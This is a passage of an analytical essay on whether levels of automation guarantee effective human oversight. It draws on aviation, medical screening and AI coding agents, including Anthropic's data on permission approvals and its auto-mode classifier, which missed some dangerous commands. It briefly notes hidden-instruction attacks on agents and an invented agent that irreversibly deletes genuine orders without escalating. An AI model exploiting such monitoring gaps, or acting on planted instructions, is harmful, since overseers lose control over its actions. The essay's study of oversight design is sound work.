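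In June 2026, EASA proposed a third issue of its concept paper that would extend the guidance to level 3, where the user may be remote or absent. The consultation closed on 12 August. Neither document is a final rule.

The agency made its most direct statement about supervision the following month. In *EASA's Approach to Artificial Intelligence in Aviation*, EASA (2026) told aviation authorities from Asia and the Pacific that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough. It called for a "clear and workable human role", which includes training, responsibility, alerts, override and recovery. It suggested that authorities ask applicants whether a person can realistically perform the expected role in both normal and abnormal operations. It also warned that people may trust a system too much or too little.

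That is a better question than who has the final say. To answer it, an applicant would have to explain how a pilot who had been managing the trim would notice a wrong speed, and how quickly. Pointing to an override button would not be enough. However, EASA offers it as a possible question for early discussions, and an authority would still need evidence from trials to judge the answer.

The same paper sets out a principle for the AI tools that approved aviation organisations use in their own work. A tool may not need formal qualification if somebody fully and independently verifies its output, but it does if people rely on that output in a safety-related activity without such verification. Suppose software looks for cracks in X-ray pictures of a wing. One inspector examines every picture before seeing the software's answer, and another looks only at the places the software has marked. Both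 could sign the same form, but only the first provides independent verification, because the second will miss any crack that the software missed.

### What a clinician must do

American doctors bill for their services with codes that the American Medical Association maintains. In *Developing current procedural terminology codes that describe the work performed by machines*, Frank, Jarrin and colleagues (2022) describe the Association's classification of software in those codes. It has three categories, assistive, augmentative and autonomous, and divides the last into three levels.

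| Category | What the software does | What the clinician must do |
|---|---|---|
| Assistive | Detects relevant data without analysing them | Interpret the data and report |
| Augmentative | Analyses or measures the data | Interpret the result and report |
| Autonomous I | Reaches a conclusion and offers a diagnosis or treatment options | Act, if anything is to happen; she may contest the conclusion |
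| Autonomous II | Reaches a conclusion and starts the process, with an alert and a chance to override | Override it if it is wrong; some steps may still need her action |
| Autonomous III | Reaches a conclusion and starts the process | Take the initiative to contest it |

The three autonomous levels roughly correspond to approval, veto and takeover, in that order. The classification sets no minimum time for an override and includes no test of whether the clinician can recognise a wrong conclusion. This is partly because it is meant to describe a service for payment, and a medical licence is supposed to ensure the clinician's competence. But a licence in general practice doesn't qualify someone to read every kind of image that software can now interpret.

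Screening for diabetic retinopathy, a disease that damages the retina, shows the difficulty. In 2018 the American regulator authorised an autonomous screening system. Staff in an ordinary clinic photograph the patient's eyes, and the software decides whether to refer the patient to an eye specialist. In *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system for detection of diabetic retinopathy in primary care offices*, Abràmoff and colleagues (2018) tested the system on 900 people with diabetes. It detected 87.2 per cent of those with more than mild disease and correctly cleared 90.7 per cent of the others.

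Suppose a clinic screens 1,000 people, of whom 200 have the disease. At those rates, the software refers about 174 of the 200 and misses 26. It also refers about 74 people who don't have the disease. The specialist examines everyone referred and can correct those 74 mistakes. No specialist sees the roughly 752 people who receive a reassuring result, including the 26 whom the software missed.

Their family doctor has the authority to refer any of them anyway. To use it well, she would have to pick out 26 people from 752, usually without the training to read the photographs. She may have good reason to overrule the software if she knows that one patient has had badly controlled diabetes for twenty years, or that another has complained of blurred vision. For most of the others, she has no basis for deciding. If she referred all 752 to be safe, the screening would serve no purpose.

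Her lack of expertise is also the reason for using the system, which brings screening to places without a specialist. Requiring her to confirm each result would put her name on the decision but add very little evidence. Having a specialist re-examine a random sample of the cleared patients would be more useful, because it would at least show whether the software was missing more people than it did in the trial. That check would test the system as a whole and wouldn't help a particular patient outside the sample.

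### Seeing the road and seeing the answer

A driver has an advantage over this doctor because she can look through the windscreen and see a person crossing the road without relying on the car's software. Looking takes about a second and needs no skill that a driver lacks. The operator in Tempe could have done so at any time, which is why the Board could conclude that attention would probably have been enough to avoid the crash.

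A driver supervising an automated car can see a pedestrian and know what the car ought to do, but she has to guess whether the car will do it. She can't see that the software has just reclassified the pedestrian as a bicycle, and the car may look normal until it is too late to stop. If she brakes whenever she is unsure, she will brake for many things that the car was about to handle.

A doctor with a doubtful scan is often in the reverse position. She knows exactly what the software has concluded and may have hours to respond, but the evidence to settle the matter could be a biopsy, a second scan or the course of the disease over the next six months. More time helps her only if she can use it to get such evidence. Looking at the same image again beside the software's answer may just persuade her to accept that answer.

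Drivers also usually get faster feedback than doctors on whether they were right to override the automation. A driver who brakes needlessly usually realises it within seconds, while a doctor who overrules the software's correct diagnosis may never hear how the patient fared. After a year, the driver may have a rough idea of which situations her car handles badly, while the doctor could have seen far more cases and learned less about when to distrust the software.

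Some medical work is different. In *Medical robotics*, Yang and colleagues (2017) proposed six levels of autonomy for surgical robots, from no autonomy to performing an entire operation without a human. At level 2, a surgeon indicates where a row of stitches should go, then monitors the robot as it sews and intervenes as needed. She can see a loose stitch about as directly as a driver sees a pedestrian, and she knows how to do the stitching herself.

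At level 4 the robot makes medical decisions under a qualified doctor's supervision, much as a trainee surgeon operates under a senior one. This supervision covers some work that the surgeon can check by eye and some that she often can't. She can see a mistake in the robot's stitches, but if it decides that the edge of a tumour is clear and stops cutting, she often can't confirm this by looking. She then has to decide whether it is worth sending a sample to a pathologist, which typically takes about twenty minutes while the patient remains under anaesthetic.

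## User roles in scales for AI agents

An AI agent is a model that carries out a task in many steps by using tools, such as a web browser, a command line or a company's database. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) points out that researchers and companies use different definitions, but the one above covers the coding agents that many software developers now supervise. A coding agent reads a project's files, edits them, and runs commands to test the result.

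The developer's position is somewhere between the driver's and the doctor's. She can read the code and often run it to see what happens. But the code may be long and unfamiliar, and some of the agent's actions, such as reading a file of passwords, may not show up in it.

### Five roles for the user

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, name each of their five levels after the user's role. They define autonomy as how far developers have designed an agent to operate without the user's involvement. By this definition, autonomy is a design choice separate from capability. A company could make a very capable agent consult its user before every action, or let a weak one run unattended on a simple job.

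| Level and role | What the user sees | What she can stop or change | When the agent asks her |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Operator | Her own work, with help from the agent | Everything, since the agent waits for her call or approval | Before any action it suggests |
| 2 Collaborator | A shared plan and everyone's progress | Any step; she can edit the agent's work or take it over | Often, as they divide the work |
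| 3 Consultant | The agent's plan and its results so far | She can pause it and request changes, but may be unable to take over | When it wants her knowledge or preferences |
| 4 Approver | The plan, for information only | Actions that require approval, some of which she can specify beforehand | When it is stuck or about to do something consequential |
| 5 Observer | Activity logs | Everything at once, with an emergency off switch | Never |

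Suppose an online shop's website sometimes records an order twice. A developer wants an agent to fix the bug and delete the existing duplicates from the database. The agent would treat two orders as duplicates if the same customer bought the same items on the same day. This rule finds the real duplicates, but it also matches orders from customers who came back that day to buy the same items again.

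At level 1, the developer decides what counts as a duplicate. She asks the agent to write a query for her rule, then reads the query and runs it. She might choose the same bad rule, but she at least has to think about it.

At level 2, the agent drafts a plan and the user edits it. She fixes the bug herself and leaves the deletion to the agent. She can watch its progress and take over at any moment, though she may be too absorbed in the bug to look.

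At level 3, the agent plans the whole job and consults the user along the way. If it asks whether a customer might buy the same thing twice in a day, she will probably say yes, which corrects the mistake before it does harm. If it only asks how she wants the report formatted, the consultation won't catch the mistake.

At level 4, the agent fixes the bug, tries the deletion on a copy of the database, and then requests approval to delete 1,412 orders from the live one. The number looks plausible, but the user may not see the rule that produced it. At level 5, the agent deletes the orders before the user reads the log. The off switch would prevent further deletions but wouldn't restore those orders.

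The developer can give or withhold approval at both level 1 and level 4, but she knows more when she does so at level 1 because she has just worked out the rule herself. Level 3 may give her less power than level 2, since she may no longer be able to take over, but one good question from the agent could help her more than a takeover button she never thinks to press.

For level 4, Feng and colleagues leave open how to prevent "meaningless rubber stamping" and how an agent can reliably tell which actions are consequential. An agent that classifies the deletion as routine tidying won't ask for approval.

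The roles can also be hard to apply. When Wu, Wermke and colleagues piloted a survey of developers in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), participants found the five options difficult and slow to interpret. The researchers replaced them with a plain scale from close supervision to independent work. The difficulty may be partly because real products mix the levels. An agent that plans an entire job by itself but asks before every command resembles level 4 in its planning and level 1 in its approvals.

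Feng and colleagues suggest determining an agent's level with "assisted evaluation". The agent first attempts a set of tasks alone, and if it succeeds often enough, it is at level 5. If not, a standby user gives approvals in the next round, then advice in the one after, and so on until the agent passes. The least user involvement it needs to pass determines its level.

The evaluation fits awkwardly with the paper's definition, because an agent with no approval button that fails half its tasks has a level 5 design but wouldn't pass at level 5. The evaluation also measures how much help the agent needs, so a standby user who approved every request without reading it would produce the same result as a careful one if the requests were sound.

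### The AI's role and its share of the task

The earlier *Levels of AGI* (2023), by Meredith Ringel Morris and her colleagues at Google DeepMind, instead described the AI's role, ranking it as a tool, a consultant, a collaborator, an expert and finally an agent. Its "consultant" is an AI that advises a person on request, whereas at Feng's level 3 the person advises the AI on request, so "consultant level" could describe two nearly opposite arrangements. Feng and colleagues object that earlier frameworks associated powerful capabilities with the higher levels. They think a capable model can be useful at any level.

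In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) grade autonomy by how much an agent does without oversight. They treat it as one of four dimensions, along with efficacy (how much the agent can affect its environment), goal complexity and generality. They argue that full autonomy, their level A.5, is generally undesirable because the person the agent serves loses control of it.

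Measuring the share of a task done without oversight avoids choosing a role for the user, but some parts of a task matter more than others. If the shop's agent takes 50 steps and the developer oversees one of them, the agent does 98 per cent of the steps alone, whether the step she oversees is choosing a file name or deleting 1,412 orders.

*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) uses a scale that rises as the user provides less input and the agent's developers write less of the code that controls it. The paper concludes that people cede more control at each higher level. Including the developers' part adds information that the user's role alone does not give, because a developer who wrote the sequence of steps knows roughly what the program will do even if nobody watches it.

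In *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy*, Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025) tried to determine an agent's autonomy by reading its code without running it. They scored ten applications built with AutoGen, an open-source framework for agents, on their possible impact and on the oversight they allowed. A setting in AutoGen controls whether an agent consults a person always, only about when to finish, or never. Seven of the ten applications received the highest autonomy score for human involvement.

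Even under "always", the agent may continue after a delay without an answer if the application's developer has set up an automatic reply, which makes approval more like a veto. Cihon and colleagues also ask whether an agent that needs approval after every mouse click is more or less autonomous than one that needs it only after trying several search tools. They suggest the answer may depend on which actions follow the approval. They add that judging human involvement properly would require understanding the users' competence, which code inspection can't reveal.

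### What the agent can reach

Feng and colleagues distinguish autonomy from agency, which depends largely on the tools an agent has. A program that runs all day unsupervised but can only use a calculator has less agency than one that asks before each step but has access to the web, files and databases.

*Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (Safin and Balta, 2026) gives agency its own five-level scale. At level 1, the model works only with the text it receives. At level 2 it gets safe local tools, and at level 3 it can read outside sources but not change them. At level 4 it can make outside changes that are easy to undo, such as drafts, and at level 5 it can make ones that are hard to undo, such as payments and final submissions.

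On this scale, permanently deleting the shop's orders is level 5. If the agent hides the orders for thirty days before deleting them, that may be level 4, although the warehouse could cancel deliveries in the meantime. The developer is an approver in both designs and presses the same button. In the second, a wrong approval is an inconvenience rather than a loss if somebody notices it within thirty days. Customers who really ordered twice will probably complain, but a mistake in an internal report might go unnoticed for much longer.

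Safin and Balta argue that the autonomy and agency scales constrain each other. People have fewer chances to correct an agent with more autonomy, so its designers should usually give it less agency. An agent that monitors new laws and posts summaries might run alone because it can't alter any official record. Their guide is qualitative and gives no formula for how much agency a given amount of autonomy allows.

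They also distinguish between two ways for an agent to stop. With a checkpoint, the agent always pauses at a step the designer chose in advance. With escalation, it pauses when it judges that it can't or shouldn't continue alone. Escalation spares the user many interruptions but, like a level 3 car's takeover request, it relies on the system to recognise its own limits. The shop's agent treats its rule for duplicates as certain, so it wouldn't escalate, but a checkpoint before any deletion would still stop it.

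Other frameworks from 2026 make similar separations. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) gives an agent one level for what it can do and another for the autonomy an organisation allows it. The first level informs the second but does not determine it. Liu, Saxena and Asthana (2026), in *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)*, combine Feng's levels with twelve separate scores, including reversibility, the systems an agent can reach, and the actions it has authority to take. A high score on any of the twelve puts the agent in the highest risk tier. The shop's agent would be in that tier because its deletions are irreversible, even if the developer approved every one. However, an agent that needs a person for every action counts as low risk on the autonomy score, whether or not the person reads the requests.

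### Operator, supervisor and accountable owner

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) divides human oversight of AI-run software security into three roles. The operator performs or approves individual actions. The supervisor sets the limits within which the machine may act alone, monitors it, can halt it, and audits a sample of its work. The accountable owner decides what the system should do, accepts the remaining risk, and answers for the outcome.

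At the shop, the operator is the developer who receives the deletion request. The supervisor might be a team leader who decided that deletions of more than a hundred orders need approval. The accountable owner might be the head of the business, who has to decide whether two identical orders on one day are a duplicate. Feng's single "user" could be any of them, including the developer, who may never have spoken to a customer.

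Separating the roles is useful here because the mistake is in the rule. If the agent tests its own work against the rule, every test will pass, and a developer who checks that the code follows the rule will find nothing wrong. Someone has to check whether the rule itself is right, and Ghanem gives that job to the accountable owner, who he wants to be independent of the team that builds or runs the model. A small company may have to give all three roles to one person, who should at least know which role she is performing when she presses "approve".

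Ghanem's conditions for approval are stricter than Feng's. The operator needs competence, evidence and enough time, and should form a judgment before seeing the machine's recommendation. These conditions are hard to meet for somebody who receives a hundred requests a day, but Ghanem argues that an operator who can't meet them shouldn't count as oversight.

### More output than anyone can read

Suppose an agent changes 4,000 lines of code in an afternoon and a developer can carefully read 400 lines an hour. She needs ten hours to review the changes, by which time the agent could have produced several thousand more lines. In Wu and colleagues' survey of 203 developers, 69 per cent agreed that line-by-line review couldn't keep up with agent-generated code. About half also found it difficult to spot problems in plausible-looking code.

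An approver in this position has to rely on something shorter than the work itself, such as a summary, test results, or a sample. The agent's summary may repeat its mistake. A sample is better evidence because she can compare it with what she knows about the shop.

Suppose 5 per cent of the 1,412 orders are genuine. If the developer checks 20 at random, the chance that at least one is genuine is 1 − .95²⁰, or about 64 per cent. With 60 orders it is about 95 per cent. If she would recognise a genuine order only half the time, her chance of finding one among the 60 falls to about 78 per cent. Sampling is still far better than approving a number, and it takes much less time than reading all 1,412 orders. But it works poorly for rare mistakes, and she would usually miss one wrong line among 4,000.

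Ghanem argues that when there are many requests, a supervisor who approves each one catches fewer errors than one who lets the machine act within strict bounds and audits a sample afterwards. The argument is plausible, but it rests on earlier research into complacency rather than a direct comparison of the two arrangements. It also depends on actions within the bounds being reversible or doing limited harm, because an audit can't restore an order the agent has permanently deleted.

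Developers seem to want something similar. In a survey of 21 experienced users reported in *Hedwig* (2026), 11 preferred the agent to check in at key milestones. Their most common concern, shared by 13, was subtle bugs that pass review. Fewer interruptions may give them more time to look for such bugs at each milestone, but they will also have more work to inspect when the agent stops.

### How often users approve and interrupt

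The largest body of data on what users do comes from Anthropic, which published figures from the use of its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2026. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, new users let the agent run with fully automatic approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in over 40 per cent. Interruptions also rose with experience, from about 5 per cent of work steps to around 9 per cent.

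In Anthropic's interpretation, experienced users stop approving each step and instead let the agent work, stepping in when something goes wrong. This would be a move from approval towards takeover, and it could be sensible. But the agent required manual approval by default at the time, so some of the change may be people adjusting the product to their taste, as Anthropic acknowledges in the text reprinted in The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). People who disliked the agent may also have stopped using it long before their 750th session.

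A user may interrupt an agent to add a detail she forgot, so an interruption doesn't show that she caught an error. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, the most common reasons for intervening were that the agent had misunderstood the task (65 per cent), chosen a poor approach (54 per cent) or changed more than the developer asked for (51 per cent). Only 34 per cent mentioned a risky or destructive command.

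The same survey suggests that developers who review an agent's code carefully are no more careful than others when approving its actions. Of the developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61 per cent often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67 per cent of the others, which is not a significant difference. Developers who had heard of security or privacy problems with agents were more likely to approve without close review than those who hadn't (70 per cent against 43), even after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long they had used agents. One participant in an interview study, *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), admitted to often approving requests without much thought when rushing to finish something.

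These are self-reports from volunteers, so the percentages may not hold for developers in general. Developers who inspected diffs, which show what changed in the code, were less likely to approve four types of sensitive action, including destructive commands, without close review. A diff gives them something specific to check, but developers who read diffs may also be more careful in general.

Amplifying's *Coding Agents* used public records to count 230 agent-written changes that projects on the code-sharing site GitHub accepted in May and June 2026, and found that 44.3 per cent had no human reviewer on the site. The person running the agent may still have checked some of these changes before submitting them. The count also omits rejected changes, where a reviewer is most likely to have found a problem.

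### What a 97 per cent approval rate shows

In August 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Code would stop asking for most approvals by default. In "auto mode", a separate classifier checks each action and blocks those it classifies as risky. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users had been approving 97 per cent of permission prompts, and that 25 per cent of interactive sessions started in a mode that bypassed the prompts.

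One would expect a high approval rate if nearly all the commands were safe. If ten of 1,000 prompts are for dangerous commands, a developer who refuses those ten and twenty harmless ones has an approval rate of 97 per cent. A developer who refuses thirty harmless commands and approves every dangerous one has the same rate.

Users rejected 39 per cent of the plans the agent presented, so they don't approve everything out of habit. A plan describes the whole job in ordinary language before the agent has done much work. It is closer to what Feng's consultant sees than to a single command. But people may reject a plan because they prefer a different approach, not because it contains an error.

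Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study to find out whether people catch dangerous commands. In each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The testers refused 143 of these commands (13.6 per cent), while auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89 per cent). The testers refused about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after fifty or more prompts.

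In this experiment, a person's approval would have added almost nothing to the automatic check. Auto mode missed 116 commands, and the testers refused only six of those, so putting a tester behind the classifier would have raised the number caught from 937 to 943.

The testers weren't working on their own projects, so developers with a real database to lose might do better. Anthropic also had an interest in the result because it was about to change the product. It didn't report how often the testers or auto mode rejected safe commands in this study. Those rates matter because a classifier that blocked every command would have caught all 1,053 dangerous ones but been useless.

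The software developer Simon Willison accepts that constant confirmation makes people click without thinking, and that auto mode is the better solution. But he points out that auto mode still missed 11 per cent of the dangerous commands, and he worries more about attackers who hide instructions in material the agent reads.

Auto mode is hard to place among Feng's five roles. The user can still interrupt and give instructions, so she is more than an observer, but a classifier now makes most of the decisions that an approver would make. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. To do so, the user has to know that such a change is coming, but the agent might not stop for her approval if the classifier labels the change safe.

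## What the levels leave out about checking advice

The paid testers in Anthropic's study could have refused every dangerous command, and they refused about one in seven. Their level of automation would have been the same if they had refused them all. The argument against relying on levels as a guide to safety is short:

1. A level specifies who may decide, and what happens if the person does nothing.
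2. Two systems at the same level can differ in how well the supervisor can tell right advice from wrong.
3. The safety gained from her power to refuse depends on how well she can do this.
4. So the level doesn't determine the safety gained.

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) gives an example that shows how two systems at the same level can differ. A program is given a maze and answers whether any path leads from the entrance to the exit, and a person accepts or rejects the answer. If the program only answers yes or no, she can't check it without solving the maze herself. If it also draws the path, she can check whether the line crosses a wall. Her authority is the same in both versions. The drawing doesn't help with every answer, though. If the line crosses a wall, that path is wrong, but another may exist, and when the program answers "no", it has no path to draw.

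Requiring approval can make a system safer even when the supervisor can't tell right actions from wrong ones. It delays the action, and a delay might have saved the Tornado. A supervisor who refuses a tenth of all actions at random also stops a tenth of the wrong ones, but switching the machine off one day in ten would do the same.

Levels still matter to safety. At level 10 the person can't refuse, so even good judgment can't prevent anything. A level can therefore rule out a benefit from supervision, but it can't guarantee one. The level may also affect how well people judge, if they lose track of the situation when they no longer choose actions.

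### Catching errors and refusing more often

Advice can be right or wrong, and a person can accept or reject it, which gives four outcomes.

| | Person accepts | Person rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Advice is right | Correct acceptance | Under-reliance |
| Advice is wrong | Over-reliance (a commission error) | Correct rejection |

In a hypothetical example, a boiler repair firm uses level 5 software, which recommends a repair and orders the part if a technician approves. Of 1,000 recommendations, 100 are wrong. One technician, Ruth, detects 80 per cent of the wrong ones, and another, Tom, detects 10 per cent.

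| | Ruth | Tom |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong advice rejected | 80 | 10 |
| Wrong advice accepted | 20 | 90 |
| Right advice rejected | 20 | 90 |
| Right advice accepted | 880 | 810 |
| Total accepted | 900 | 900 |

Ruth and Tom both approve 900 recommendations, but Ruth lets 20 wrong repairs through and Tom lets 90 through. The approval rate doesn't show this difference, as is also true of Claude Code's permission prompts. Tom rejects a tenth of the wrong advice and a tenth of the right advice, so he does no better than if he chose at random.

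Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people pick out faint signals, separates two things that an approval rate mixes together. One is sensitivity, the ability to tell the cases apart. The other is the criterion, or how much evidence a person needs before she responds. The usual measure of sensitivity is

*d*′ = *z*(share of wrong advice rejected) − *z*(share of right advice rejected)

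where *z* converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve. Ruth's *d*′ is about 2.85 and Tom's is zero. If a manager tells Tom to be more suspicious and he starts rejecting half of everything, he will catch 50 wrong repairs instead of 10. He will also reject 450 right ones, and his *d*′ will still be zero.

*Beyond Recommender* (2024) found something like this trade-off when an AI played devil's advocate, which reduced over-reliance but increased under-reliance. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) adds that a recommendation can change how much evidence a person thinks is enough. Two designs may therefore produce equally good results overall but lead to different kinds of mistakes.

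*An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) calculates how widely the accuracy of people's decisions can vary when an AI is right two-thirds of the time and people follow it two-thirds of the time. They are always right if they override only its wrong recommendations, but right just a third of the time if they override only its correct ones.

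Suppose Ruth and Tom diagnose the boilers whose recommendations they reject, and each gets 70 per cent of these right. Tom makes 810 + 70 = 880 correct repairs, or 88 per cent. The software alone would have got 90 per cent right, so the firm would do better without him. Ruth is no better at diagnosing boilers, but she gets 880 + 70 = 950 right because she takes over mostly where the software has failed. This assumes that Tom may reach the same answer as the software after thinking it over. If he always insisted on a different repair, he could get at most 82 per cent right.

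Tom's 88 per cent is between what he and the software would each achieve alone. *Supporting detection of hostile intentions* describes this as the usual result when people work with automated aids. Random overrides are only one way to produce it.

### What a supervisor needs in order to check

To check advice, a supervisor needs independent evidence, the competence to read it, enough time and a reason to make the effort. If she can't check everything, she also needs to know where the system tends to fail. Fok and Weld draw on a similar list from research on group problem solving. In that research, a member who can't solve a problem may still recognise the answer when somebody demonstrates it, if the group has enough information and the member who knows the answer has the ability, motivation and time to show it.

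We can test these conditions by removing them one at a time from an invented case. A hospital pharmacist approves antibiotic doses recommended by software, which calculates them from the weight in the patient's record. For one patient, a clerk has entered 150 pounds as 150 kilograms. The patient weighs 68 kilograms, so the recommended dose is more than twice what it should be. The ward's chart has the right weight, and comparing it with the record takes three minutes.

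Without the ward chart, the pharmacist has no independent evidence of the patient's weight. She is expert and unhurried, and she knows that weights in the record are sometimes wrong, so she recalculates the dose by hand. She gets the same answer as the software because she uses the same weight. She could refuse every dose for a patient recorded as heavy, but most patients recorded as heavy really are heavy.

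If the chart is available but a colleague from another department is covering for her, he may see both weights and still approve the dose. He doesn't know that this drug is dosed by weight, so the discrepancy looks like a clerical matter to him.

The pharmacist can run out of time even without a countdown. If she has 300 recommendations to approve in an eight-hour shift, she has 96 seconds for each, about half the time the comparison takes. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* reports that people are least likely to catch errors when the system is usually reliable, they have several tasks at once, and they are near the end of a shift.

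A pharmacist who has three minutes to check the advice for each patient may still have little reason to do it. If one recommendation in 1,000 is wrong, she will spend 50 hours checking, on average, for each error she finds. The hospital might think this worthwhile for a dangerous drug. But if her manager notices only how many prescriptions she gets through, checking makes her look less productive. A more reliable system gives her even less reason to check, because each check is less likely to find an error.

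Unlike the other conditions, knowing where the system fails is unnecessary if the pharmacist has time to check everything. Suppose she can check only 50 of 500 recommendations, and 20 of the 500 are wrong, all for the 50 patients who came from a clinic that weighs people in pounds. If she knows about the clinic, she can check those patients and catch all 20 errors, but if she picks 50 patients at random, she will catch two on average. Fok and Weld give the example of an experienced photographer who overrides a camera's automatic exposure in snow. Such knowledge can also mislead the pharmacist if another clinic starts making the same mistake, because she will still be checking the first clinic's patients.

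According to *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), Sterz, Baum and colleagues argue in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) that a person oversees a system effectively if and only if she has causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions. A level roughly describes causal power, so on their account even the best possible description of authority would cover only one of the four requirements. Epistemic access covers the evidence and the ability to understand it, while self-control and fitting intentions concern whether she can and will act on what she knows.

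### Appropriate reliance

Researchers call the ideal "appropriate reliance", but they disagree about what it is and how to measure it. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) describes trust as an attitude that affects how people rely on a machine. Trust is easy to measure with a questionnaire, but a person who trusts a system highly may accept its mistakes, and one who distrusts it may have to use it anyway. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments that measured behaviour instead. It adopts a definition that requires people to be able to tell correct AI advice from incorrect and to act on the difference.

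Ten of the 22 experiments used what Raees and Papangelis call the traditional view, which compares the advice with the final decision, much as the four-outcome table does. This can credit people with telling good advice from bad when they haven't done so. A technician who doesn't read the recommendations but is often right will often agree with correct advice, and each of those cases will count in the table as a correct acceptance.

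Another ten experiments avoided this problem by having people answer before they saw the advice. Researchers can then look only at cases where the two answers differ and one is right. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) uses the two resulting measures:

- relative AI reliance: of the cases where the person began wrong and the advice was right, the share in which she switched;
- relative self-reliance: of the cases where she began right and the advice was wrong, the share in which she kept her answer.

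Someone who always follows the advice scores 1 on relative AI reliance and 0 on relative self-reliance, and someone who always ignores it scores the reverse. Someone who follows it at random in a share *q* of these cases scores *q* and 1 − *q*. The two scores therefore add to 1 for anyone who can't tell good advice from bad, and only a higher total is evidence that a person can.

A supervisor at level 5 usually sees the machine's suggestion before she has formed a view, so her approval record lacks the first answers these measures need. Having to answer first may also make people think harder than they would at work. 20 of the 22 experiments used novices, so the measures are better established than any claim about how professionals score on them.

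Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, separate following advice too often from following it in the wrong cases. Imagine that Tom and the software disagree about 100 boilers, and the software is right about 80 of them and Tom about the other 20. Following the software 80 times would be exactly the right amount. But if Tom picks those 80 at random, he will be right about 64 + 4 = 68 boilers, fewer than if he had always given in. Guo and colleagues divide such a shortfall into two losses:

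reliance loss = (*R* − *R*ᵐ)/Δ and discrimination loss = (*R*ᵐ − *B*)/Δ

*R* is the best possible score given the evidence, *R*ᵐ is the best score for someone who follows the advice as often as this person does, and *B* is that person's actual score. Δ is how far *R* exceeds the better of always following the AI and never following it. If the evidence could settle every disagreement, Tom would have *R* = *R*ᵐ = 100, *B* = 68 and Δ = 20, so his reliance loss would be zero and his discrimination loss would be 1.6.

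Guo and colleagues reanalysed a published experiment on law-school admission questions and found that people followed the AI too often, but lost far more by following it on the wrong questions. Their main estimate of *R* treats every case in the data as fully predictable, which tends to inflate the discrimination loss, though they report the same conclusions from a more cautious estimate. If they are right, telling participants to trust the AI less would have addressed the smaller of the two problems.

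All these measures judge people by whether the advice turned out to be right, which can be unfair. Fok and Weld imagine two identical loan applications for which an AI gives identical advice. One borrower repays and the other defaults, so accepting the advice counts as "appropriate" in the first case and "inappropriate" in the second, although nobody could have told the applications apart. They prefer to ask whether the person followed the AI when she could expect it to do better than she would. That seems a fairer test of a supervisor, especially if she may be blamed. It is less useful for judging a system, because a patient who gets the wrong dose is harmed whether or not the pharmacist's strategy was sensible.

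Some advice has no right answer to compare it with. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) makes this point about personal and moral questions, and notes that people who agree with an AI's conclusion may look less closely at its reasoning. Without a right answer, even a clear record of what people accepted and rejected can't be sorted into the four outcomes.

### The cost of checking

Checking a machine's work saves the supervisor time only if the check is sufficiently faster than doing the job herself. Suppose a job takes *m* minutes by hand, a thorough check takes *k* minutes, and the machine is wrong with probability *p*, in which case she must redo the job. The average time is then *k* + *pm*, which is less than *m* only if *k* < (1 − *p*)*m*. For a 20-minute job that the machine gets wrong a tenth of the time, the check has to take less than 18 minutes. Checking a maze solution by following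 the line easily meets this condition, but checking unfamiliar code by reading it may not.

*Human Oversight and Overload* (2026) uses the term "oversight burden" for the effort of reviewing, validating, repairing and integrating what AI produces in software work. It cites practitioners who report, without timings, that this sometimes takes more effort than the AI saved. The burden is small for routine code. *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* (2026) describes users checking agents' output by hand, which is tedious. The usual shortcut is running automated tests, but these may not suit the task or what the user knows.

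More information can also make advice harder to check. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three user studies. In the first, people using a wordy step-by-step record of an agent's work missed small but important errors, even though such a record looks like good evidence. The same information may be much easier to check in another form, as with the path drawn through the maze.

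*The Checking Problem* (2026) estimates how much of an AI tool's output a regulated firm has to review to keep errors within a set tolerance. If the tool gives no sign of its confidence, the firm has to review everything, because a reviewer has no basis for skipping anything. When the tool had to cite its sources and state its confidence, the share fell to 49 per cent, and errors stayed within the tolerance in 17 of 20 configurations. Having the tool verify itself reduced the share to 44 per cent, but took 2.3 times as long and was the only arrangement that exceeded the error limit. The paper also found that estimates understate the work by a factor of about 2.7 when they are made by someone who already knows which outputs are wrong, which a supervisor never knows at the time of review.

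Effort and consequences also affect whether people check at all. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) draws on experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues, in which people engaged more when checking took less effort or when errors had more noticeable consequences. It concludes that checking has to take less effort than accepting uncritically, which is hard to achieve when accepting takes one click. It also cautions that nearly all of its evidence on oversight predates agents that work for long periods on their own.

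### Three defences of the levels

One defence of the scales is that they describe only authority and were never meant to measure what critics say is missing. A description isn't wrong just because it is incomplete. Authority is also worth describing, since Ruth couldn't stop any wrong repairs without a way to reject them.

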